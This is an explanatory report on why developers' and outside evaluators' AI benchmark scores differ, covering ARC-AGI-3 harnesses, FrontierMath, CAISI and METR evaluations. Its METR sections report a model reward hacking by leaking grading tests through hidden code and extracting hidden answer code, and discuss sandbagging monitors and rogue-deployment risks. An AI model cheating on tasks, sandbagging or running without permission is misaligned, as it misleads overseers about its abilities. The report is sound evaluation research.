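The bottom row may also indicate which setting mattered more. If Astra does no private reasoning at that level, there is none to retain, so the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% presumably comes from compaction and a fuller record of the game. This could also explain why Astra scored lower in the Standard harness with low effort than with none. A model without private reasoning has to think in its reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into private text, which the harness discards. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so part of the dip could be chance.

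All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had exceeded the limit earlier in the year, and ARC Prize responded by planning a hard maximum for each game. A strict limit would have hurt Astra more in the Standard harness, where it spent more on the same games.

### The dispute over provider settings

ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same conditions and see how they handle an unfamiliar problem without help from human engineers. A scaffold can contain a lot of that help. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. One scaffold raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such scaffolds don't carry over to new games or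 to other kinds of work.

It also argues that the Standard harness provides everything a player needs. The model sees each grid and can choose what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with that.

OpenAI objects that the Standard harness tests the model under conditions its customers rarely encounter. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. It therefore recommends the same settings to anyone comparing models.

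A shared interface may also suit some models better than others, as CORE-Agent did on CORE-Bench. According to The Decoder, the two sides disagreed over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model with an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize replied that it doesn't use provider-specific settings for its official scores, to keep comparisons fair.

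Some of ARC Prize's principles favour OpenAI here. The foundation tries to give people and models the same test. Its human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The *ARC-AGI-3* report also accepts that a model may use its own tools behind a general-purpose interface, where outsiders can't see them. It predicts that the best general ideas from outside scaffolds will eventually be built in behind that interface, as step-by-step reasoning was. Retained reasoning and compaction are features of this kind.

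François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, made a similar distinction. The Decoder reports that he ruled out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the interface can switch on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

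Scaffolds that fail Chollet's criterion can score far higher. In Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Schema reached 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set, compared with 38.3% for OpenAI's two settings. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% on the same set with Opus 5 in its own agent system.

For the Schema score, Zeng and colleagues reran with more reasoning any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while designing the scaffold. These are good reasons to exclude the score from a leaderboard of general intelligence. But an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do with expert help should count it, and by that standard OpenAI's own 38.3% was far too low.

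### Two scores for later models

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it decided to report scores from both harnesses from then on and to label each one. Later models show similar gaps. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with those for newer models in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
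| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7%* |

*This score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It is probably a Provider Adapter score, since the figures in *Results* for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the ones in this column.

Google's model has an even larger gap than OpenAI's, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. The ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 in the Provider Adapter. That 2-point difference means little because the scores come from single runs and are close to 100%, so the Provider Adapter can no longer separate the strongest models.

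The models' scores still differ by more than 30 points in the Standard harness, but part of that gap may reflect how well each model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand, and that its notes were more precise than other models'. This may account for some of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in that harness. Writing useful notes is a real ability, but it matters less to someone using a product that keeps the model's reasoning automatically.

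Readers can still confuse the two scores. ARC Prize lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model in its summary of results, so 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 appear in the same column. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also featured the 99.9% score prominently. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, both from the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

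### ARC Prize as an outside evaluator

ARC Prize built the Standard harness to compare models, not to get the most out of each one, so the 37-point difference between Astra's best scores doesn't mean that the foundation is bad at elicitation. It got 99.9% when it used the developer's settings, with documented features available to any customer. ARC Prize also produced both scores, so they aren't paired scores in the usual sense.

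GPT-5.6 Sol provides a closer comparison. On the same public games, it scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's, so ARC Prize's setup produced only about a third of the score. The main difficulty was knowing which settings the model needed. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and recognised the problem when it read the transcripts. ARC Prize had also read transcripts closely, and Chollet mentioned many discussions with OpenAI about how to test its models, especially about compaction. Even so, the benchmark had been public for four months before OpenAI published its results.

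This may happen on other tests as well. OpenAI mentions an earlier case in which a model scored low on a public benchmark because a generic scaffold dropped its reasoning.

The size of the error would depend on the task. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier versions of the benchmark, ask for an answer to each puzzle without a series of moves, so the model has no reasoning from earlier moves to lose. ARC-AGI-3 is probably close to the worst case, since a game can last for hundreds of moves and almost everything the player knows about it comes from earlier moves. In a programming task, a model that has lost its reasoning can still reread the files it has written. An evaluator can measure the effect by running a few tasks with the developer's memory settings on and off.

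## Other models scored by both the developer and outsiders

ARC Prize itself produced both of its scores for GPT-6 Astra. More often, a developer publishes one score, an outside evaluator later publishes another, and readers have to work out why they differ. The cause may be elicitation, but the two sides may also have tested different versions of the model, used different questions or marked the answers differently.

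### Matching scores on GPQA Diamond

Developers and outside evaluators agree most closely on tests that don't need a scaffold. GPQA Diamond is one such test, with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Epoch AI compared published scores on it with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference |
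| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large* | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

*Mistral didn't report a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.

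None of the differences is statistically significant, though Epoch's test could not have detected gaps smaller than about 4 to 6 points. Excluding Mistral, the developers' scores are higher for six of the seven models, and the average lead is about 1 point. Even if that lead is real, it would rarely change a safety decision.

The two sides didn't use identical setups. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four public versions of the test, with different prompts and settings. When Epoch varied the prompt and the temperature (how random the model's word choice is) for gpt-oss, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores from repeated runs of a single version varied about as much. On a test like this, an outsider who has the released model and lets it reason at sufficient length can more or less match the developer's score.

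### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known disagreement is over FrontierMath, a set of maths problems created by Epoch that can take experts hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI said its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved around 2%. Epoch tested o3 after its release and on 18 April 2025 reported a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

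OpenAI's December score came from an earlier version of o3 than the one it released. OpenAI said the released version was "tuned for speed" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

The two scores may also come from different sets of problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. This probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set means 45 correct answers. If Epoch kept those problems in the newer set, a model that solved the same 45 and failed all the new ones would still score about 16%.

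Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more compute per problem. OpenAI's December results support the compute explanation, because they included a lower score for o3 that matched the one Epoch later measured. If OpenAI got that lower score by running the same model with less compute, as seems likely, then compute alone could produce a gap of about 15 points. This doesn't prove that compute caused the gap with Epoch, because the effects of a different model and different problems might have cancelled each other out.

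Elicitation therefore probably explains much of the o3 gap, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Epoch had the same problem with o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch explained its different result in much the same way and admitted, "We lack full insight into their methods."

OpenAI also had closer ties to FrontierMath than most developers have to an outside test. It funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. A developer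 that can study some of the problems might tune its setup to them, which would raise its score without making the model better at maths in general. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3, but an outside evaluator can't rule it out from the scores alone.

### OpenAI's 2026 scores on FrontierMath

OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. These figures aren't comparable with o3's, which came from the easier Tiers 1 to 3. The launch announcement quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calling Astra the end of one era and the start of another, but it gives only OpenAI's scores for the two models and none measured by Epoch.

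To produce a comparable outside score, Epoch AI would have to use the same revised problems and a similar amount of reasoning. OpenAI publishes the highest score a model achieves at any level of reasoning effort. Epoch AI uses consistent settings across models, so it might not test Astra at the level where the model scores highest.

The revised test is also small and appears to have 41 problems. OpenAI's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and most of the other scores in its table fit that total. If so, each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, and an outside evaluator could beat OpenAI's score for Astra by only one problem, however good its elicitation.

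### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

With open-weight models, the developer and the outsider can test exactly the same weights, which avoids one of the difficulties with o3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. The table compares its scores with the developers' for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. MMLU-Pro is another set of multiple-choice questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software.

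| Model | Test | Developer (%) | CAISI (%) | CAISI minus developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 90.4 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 73.6 | −7.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 84.5 | 83.8 | −0.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 84.6 | 89.3 | +4.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 56.2 | −15.1 |

The developers' scores come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, which lists Moonshot's results. As with Epoch's comparison, the GPQA scores are almost the same. On the programming test, CAISI reported lower scores than the developers for both models.

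CAISI (2026) attributes its generally low scores on SWE-bench Verified to differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro with its own scaffold, which had a command line and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI used the standard ReAct scaffold from AISI's open-source library, with a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens.

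CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the weighting counts tokens the model writes in full and new input tokens at 23%, then adds 2% of all input tokens, including text the model rereads. A model that writes 1,000 tokens, receives 1,500 new ones and rereads the whole conversation at every step would use up CAISI's budget after about 117 steps. Under DeepSeek's limits, it could run for about 205 steps before filling its context. Real runs will differ, but on long tasks like these, CAISI's budget would run out first.

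DeepSeek and CAISI may also have used slightly different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, of which CAISI runs 489. If DeepSeek ran all 500, its score means the model solved 403. Even if those included all 11 tasks CAISI leaves out, DeepSeek's score on the other 489 would still be 80.2%. The missing tasks therefore can't explain the 7-point gap, most of which is probably due to elicitation.

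The gap for Kimi K2 Thinking is twice as large. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company adapted the open-source scaffold SWE-agent, limited how much context the tools could take up, rewrote the instructions to suit the task, and averaged the scores from five runs. Epoch found that changing the scaffold alone can shift this model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, which is about the size of the gap between Moonshot's score and the one in CAISI (2025).

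CAISI's MMLU-Pro score was 4.7 points higher than the developer's, so the developer doesn't always get the higher score. The test doesn't need an agent scaffold, so the difference more likely comes from the prompt, the settings or the grading.

Outside evaluators can sometimes close the gap between their scores and a developer's by using the developer's published instructions. CAISI ran maths tests on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 using Z.ai's prompt, which includes instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, CAISI's scores were 5–10% lower.

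CAISI also followed DeepSeek's recommended setting for preserving the model's reasoning, the kind of setting that made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. V4 keeps its reasoning throughout a conversation only when the scaffold uses proper tool calls. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that scaffolds that send tool results as user messages may lose this benefit.

CAISI and DeepSeek also reached different conclusions, but they disagree mostly about which tests to use. DeepSeek's results suggest that V4 Pro is about as capable as US models released two months earlier, while CAISI puts it about eight months behind. CAISI included tests missing from DeepSeek's report, such as its private programming test PortBench, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and gave every model the same scaffold and budget. As with AISI's capped hacking tests, the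 gap between models may hold even if every score is too low.

### How hosting errors lower a score

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled. Many evaluators can't afford to do this with a very large model, so they pay an inference provider, a company that hosts models and answers queries over the internet. The provider can run the model badly even if the weights are identical to the developer's.

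Epoch tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

The causes Epoch identified have little to do with the model's ability. Some providers rejected queries because they had received too many. Others returned empty replies or cut replies off before the advertised limit. When gpt-oss ran on Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning effort setting did not reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. Providers also had more trouble with new models than with established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish results soon after a release.

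If a model can answer 80% of the questions on a simple quiz but the provider loses a quarter of its replies at random, the model will score 60%. For it to score 40%, the provider would have to lose half of its replies.

Agent tasks are more vulnerable because one run may need a hundred replies or more. If 1% of replies fail at random and a single failure ruins the run, only about 37% of 100-reply runs (0.99^100) will survive. A scaffold that retries failed queries can prevent most of this damage, but it can't detect a plausible reply from a model with the wrong settings.

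A careful evaluator's published results would probably be less wrong than the scores below 40% for GLM-4.6. For this experiment, Epoch made up to three attempts at each query and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it normally makes sure that no errors remain.

Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”* that it traced many of the odd scores users reported to incorrect settings, such as the wrong temperature. It then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests with reference scores. The set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each. One test uses long maths answers to expose faults that don't show up in short ones, and another checks whether the model calls tools correctly.

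The tool test matters for interpreting CAISI's results because CAISI's own checks for hosting errors did not require the model to use tools. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, and did the same for GLM-5.2 with an additional maths test. These checks would catch many faults, but a fault in tool calls could lower the SWE-bench Verified score without affecting the GPQA score. Some of the 15-point gap for Kimi K2 Thinking might come from such a fault, although the scaffold is the more likely cause.

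Using the developer's own service would avoid many of these errors, but evaluators with private test questions may not want to send them there. METR needs a provider that doesn't keep its data, which narrows the choice. In an earlier evaluation of Chinese models, METR struggled to run Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with a larger token budget because the service was unreliable. METR expected the larger budget to make little difference for the other models it tested, but couldn't say this about Qwen. Hosting problems also limited the choice of tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which therefore estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

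Closed models have fewer hosting problems, but the choice of programming interface can still affect scores. Epoch notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, in which a model helps a simulated user.

Developers also run into these difficulties when they test their rivals' models. DeepSeek left gaps in its results because two competitors' services were overloaded. Moonshot measured 38.6% for Grok 4 on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, which is lower than the 41.0% announced at the model's launch. But on a set of olympiad maths problems, it measured 76% for GPT-5, higher than the 65.6% the benchmark's creators had reported.

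### Palisade's hacking agents

Outsiders have also reported scores well above a developer's, mostly in hacking. An early example is *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. It reported 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29%, and another research team 72%.

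Palisade's researchers used simple methods, trying different prompts, giving the agent more tools and allowing several attempts at each puzzle. With their best prompting strategy, which combined ReAct with a planning step, the agent solved many of the puzzles in one or two turns.

Palisade and Google DeepMind tested different models, so the 66-point difference between their scores isn't an elicitation gap. Palisade's extra attempts would also have raised its score even with the same model and tools. Separating these causes would require running Palisade's agent on the model that Google DeepMind tested, with the same number of attempts. Palisade's result does show that simple methods could solve the puzzles by late 2024, so by then 29% was far too low an estimate of what AI models could do.

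Palisade then tried paying other people to do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests in which Palisade organised tracks that anyone could enter with an AI agent. Palisade paid $7,500 in prizes across both. The AI teams finished in the top 5% at a contest with 400 teams and in the top 10% at one with 8,000.

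These rankings have no developer's score to be compared with, and they also depend on how good the human teams were. The method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. A small evaluator could use prizes to find out whether other people's scaffolds beat its own, without hiring specialists. METR similarly suggests that a second team should try to improve on an evaluator's score.

### XBOW and GPT-5

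The GPT-5 case is more often cited against a developer's own safety assessment. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, August 2025) reported that the model had doubled the performance of XBOW's hacking agent. XBOW sells this agent, which looks for weaknesses in customers' websites and software, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. De Moor and Ziegler contrasted their finding with OpenAI's assessment that GPT-5's hacking abilities were similar to those of its predecessors.

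*GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)* (Kellogg, 2025) describes XBOW's chart of success rates on its private benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 45% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 just under 60% and GPT-5 about 85%. GPT-5's success rate was nearly twice Sonnet 4's, but its lead over Opus 4.1, the best earlier model, was much smaller.

XBOW kept its scaffold roughly constant and changed the model, so its chart compares models and doesn't measure an elicitation gap. The earlier models in Kellogg's description also come from Anthropic and Google, so comparing GPT-5 with them doesn't show whether it was better than OpenAI's previous models, which was the comparison OpenAI had made.

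The tasks were different too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in strayvoltage's *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* (2025), says the model was "unable to solve any of the cyber range scenarios unaided". A model could be much better at finding faults in websites and still fail to take over a network, so both results may be correct.

Other outsiders' experience was closer to OpenAI's. A blogger at strayvoltage tried using GPT-5 to test web applications and was unimpressed. Irregular, whose tests of GPT-5 appear in OpenAI's system card, judged the model better than earlier ones but not yet dependable for attacks. The blogger's informal trial is weak evidence, and Irregular was working with OpenAI. Still, XBOW is a specialist company, and a good result with its scaffold doesn't mean that ordinary users could get the same from GPT-5. The result is more relevant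 to what a well-resourced attacker might achieve.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites reports that third parties have used scaffolding to reveal greater hacking ability than pre-release tests found. XBOW's result is consistent with that, but it doesn't provide two scores for GPT-5 on the same tasks.

### Strands and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3

A later claim has a similar problem. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with its makers' open-source agent scaffold, against an official score of 30.16%. The scaffold is free, but the makers use the result to promote it.

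The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands mentions 25 games, which is the number in ARC-AGI-3's public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private set.

The scaffold also gives the model much more help than the official one. It converts each grid to text and saves a complete record of the game in a file. Opus 5 can search this record, write small programs to test its ideas, and then submit a list of moves. It wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Strands presents this as the same minimal scaffold that its users run every day, but the published code includes a part written for the games.

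Even so, most of the 70-point difference probably comes from the scaffold rather than the choice of games, because GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets differed by less than 6 points in ARC Prize's own scaffold. Some of the scaffold's effect may reflect tuning to these particular games. Running Strands' software on the semi-private set would show how much of the gain carries over to games its makers hadn't seen.

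### Whether a developer's score can serve as a ceiling

A developer's published score can understate what a model can do, even if outsiders usually score lower than developers on agent tasks. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5% on a test of writing attacks for recently discovered browser flaws. According to a footnote, the benchmark's limit of 300 turns held the model back, and it scored 11.5%, about twice the published figure, when it ran into fewer limits. Outsiders can also exceed a developer's best effort, as Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

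Developers sometimes publish more than one score for the same model on the same benchmark. Moonshot reports 44.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It also reports 51.0% in "Heavy Mode", which runs eight attempts in parallel and combines the results. The higher score is a better guide to what the model can do with more compute, but there is no reason to think eight attempts is the limit.

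A higher score from an outsider isn't always evidence of better elicitation. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.3% on the same exam when it could access Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets and where the model might find the answers. Moonshot blocked the site for its official score. An outsider who didn't block it would appear to beat Moonshot by 6 points.

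The developer's score is more useful as a target that an outside evaluator should be able to reach. If the outsider falls well short with the same weights, as CAISI did on SWE-bench Verified, its setup is probably missing something, and it can adjust its conclusions or try the developer's scaffold. With a closed model, this works only if the developer says which version it tested and how much compute it used. Epoch didn't have that information for o3 and could only guess why its score was 15 points lower.

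## What outside evaluators report from pre-release tests

Unlike Epoch AI with o3, METR often gets a model before its release, along with some information from the developer. It usually reports what it received and what it did to avoid under-elicitation. In 2025, METR based its conclusions mainly on its own measurements. By September 2026, for at least one model, it was relying mainly on information from the developer.

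### From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR added o3 to its time-horizon results on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. A comment in *tdko's Shortform*, an online forum thread, gives o3's time horizon as 92 minutes. In August 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, about 1.5 times as long.

METR also had access to GPT-5's reasoning traces, which it probably lacked when it tested o3. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three dangers that METR considered: models automating AI research,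 models acquiring the resources to run on their own ("rogue replication"), and strategic sabotage.

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon later rose by 55%, though the model hadn't changed, because METR had switched to a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. This increase was larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so anyone comparing a time horizon with a fixed threshold needs to know which version of the test produced it.

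For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, METR published a timeline of its access in November 2025:

- 4 November: METR gets an early version of the model.
- 5 November: It gets the same version with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions.
- 7 November: It gets a second version, also with visible reasoning.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most critical questions.
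- 11 November: OpenAI tells METR that the second version is final.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that version, and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results after the warning, so the preliminary report drew on at most about two days of clean testing. METR usually needs at least a week or two.

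METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for ways it might have badly underestimated the model. It had allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated time horizon was below an hour, though METR couldn't run exactly the same tasks there. METR also read failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but it raised GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

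METR also checked whether the test left room for a higher score. A hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best model METR had tested on it would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, so the tasks could still have measured a much stronger model than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Evidence on sandbagging was thinner, and METR itself calls it weak. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. An automated monitor screened 51 of these transcripts. In an earlier trial, it had caught 79% of artificial examples. With that detection rate, finding nothing in 51 transcripts rules out only sandbagging rates above about 7% at the 95% confidence level, assuming real sandbagging looks like the artificial examples.

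### What METR asks developers to confirm

None of these checks could tell METR whether OpenAI had an elicitation technique that METR had never heard of. Since GPT-5, METR has therefore also asked OpenAI to answer written questions about the model, and published a summary of the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They included these assurances:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
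- The abilities METR measured were consistent with the increase in training compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
- OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and used these statements to argue that the true figure was probably not far higher. It then projected the trend six months ahead. To be cautious, it took a figure near the top of the range of projections and assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model for 60 days. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR raised to 20 hours. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour time horizon was unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or keep itself running against opposition.

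This argument holds even with some under-elicitation. Even if OpenAI could have doubled the model's time horizon with a better setup, it would still have been far below 20 hours. But doubling the worst-case projection for April 2026 would have brought it to almost 27 hours, so the forecast depended more on OpenAI's answers than the conclusion about the current model did.

Asking the developer helps because it usually knows its own best results and can quickly say whether it has a better scaffold, which an outsider might need months to discover. Asking also makes a large elicitation gap harder to hide. A company could otherwise stay silent about a better setup, but once METR asks, it has to disclose the setup, decline to answer or make a false statement.

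METR can partly check the answers against other evidence. OpenAI had shared scores from other benchmarks, and both those scores and METR's own test showed a mild improvement over GPT-5. If METR had under-elicited the new model much more than GPT-5, its test would probably have shown less progress than OpenAI's benchmarks.

METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true and did not independently verify them. OpenAI's staff could also have been honest but wrong, because they could not disclose techniques that nobody had tried. The word "drastically" does not rule out smaller improvements that add up. Three techniques that each lengthened the time horizon by 40% would together nearly triple it. OpenAI's information about the 20-hour limit was also confidential, so readers can't assess it.

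Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. METR's list of questions is a modest step towards such claims. METR asks for specific statements that later evidence could contradict, for example by showing that OpenAI had kept back a much better scaffold.

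### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR assessed four companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

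METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) draws its evidence on capability from six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, eight open-ended challenges, and the companies' accounts of their own use of AI agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

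METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Information about how a company uses its own models helps check elicitation. The company's engineers work with the models every day, using its best tools, and have strong reasons to get good results. If they were getting far more out of a model than METR's tests did, the gap should show in their experience. METR says that this depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

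The public report says little about how much METR's elicitation fell short at any one company. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. The companies also controlled which of their non-public information METR could publish.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided much of what outside evaluators ask for, including the final version, a refusal-free version and access to the raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex and updated some of the answers it had given for the Frontier Risk Report. METR still couldn't produce a time horizon that it trusted.

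METR ran the model in its ReAct scaffold and detected more reward hacking, or cheating on tasks, than in any other public model it had tested there. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

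| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The range is huge because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR assumes that each doubling in task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

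Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1, and 75% of 16-hour tasks, which is odds of 3 to 1. Making the tasks 16 times as long cuts the odds to a third, so making them 16 times as long again would cut the odds to 1 to 1, a 50% success rate. The time horizon is therefore 256 hours, although the longest task in the test took only 16 hours.

Now suppose reviewers find cheating in some of the successful 16-hour runs, and the success rate on 16-hour tasks drops from 75% to 45%. The curve then crosses 50% at about 13 hours, so a 30-percentage-point drop on the longest tasks has shortened the time horizon by a factor of 20.

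Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the result. The cheating is also evidence of a different skill, since a model that can extract hidden source code has some ability to hack.

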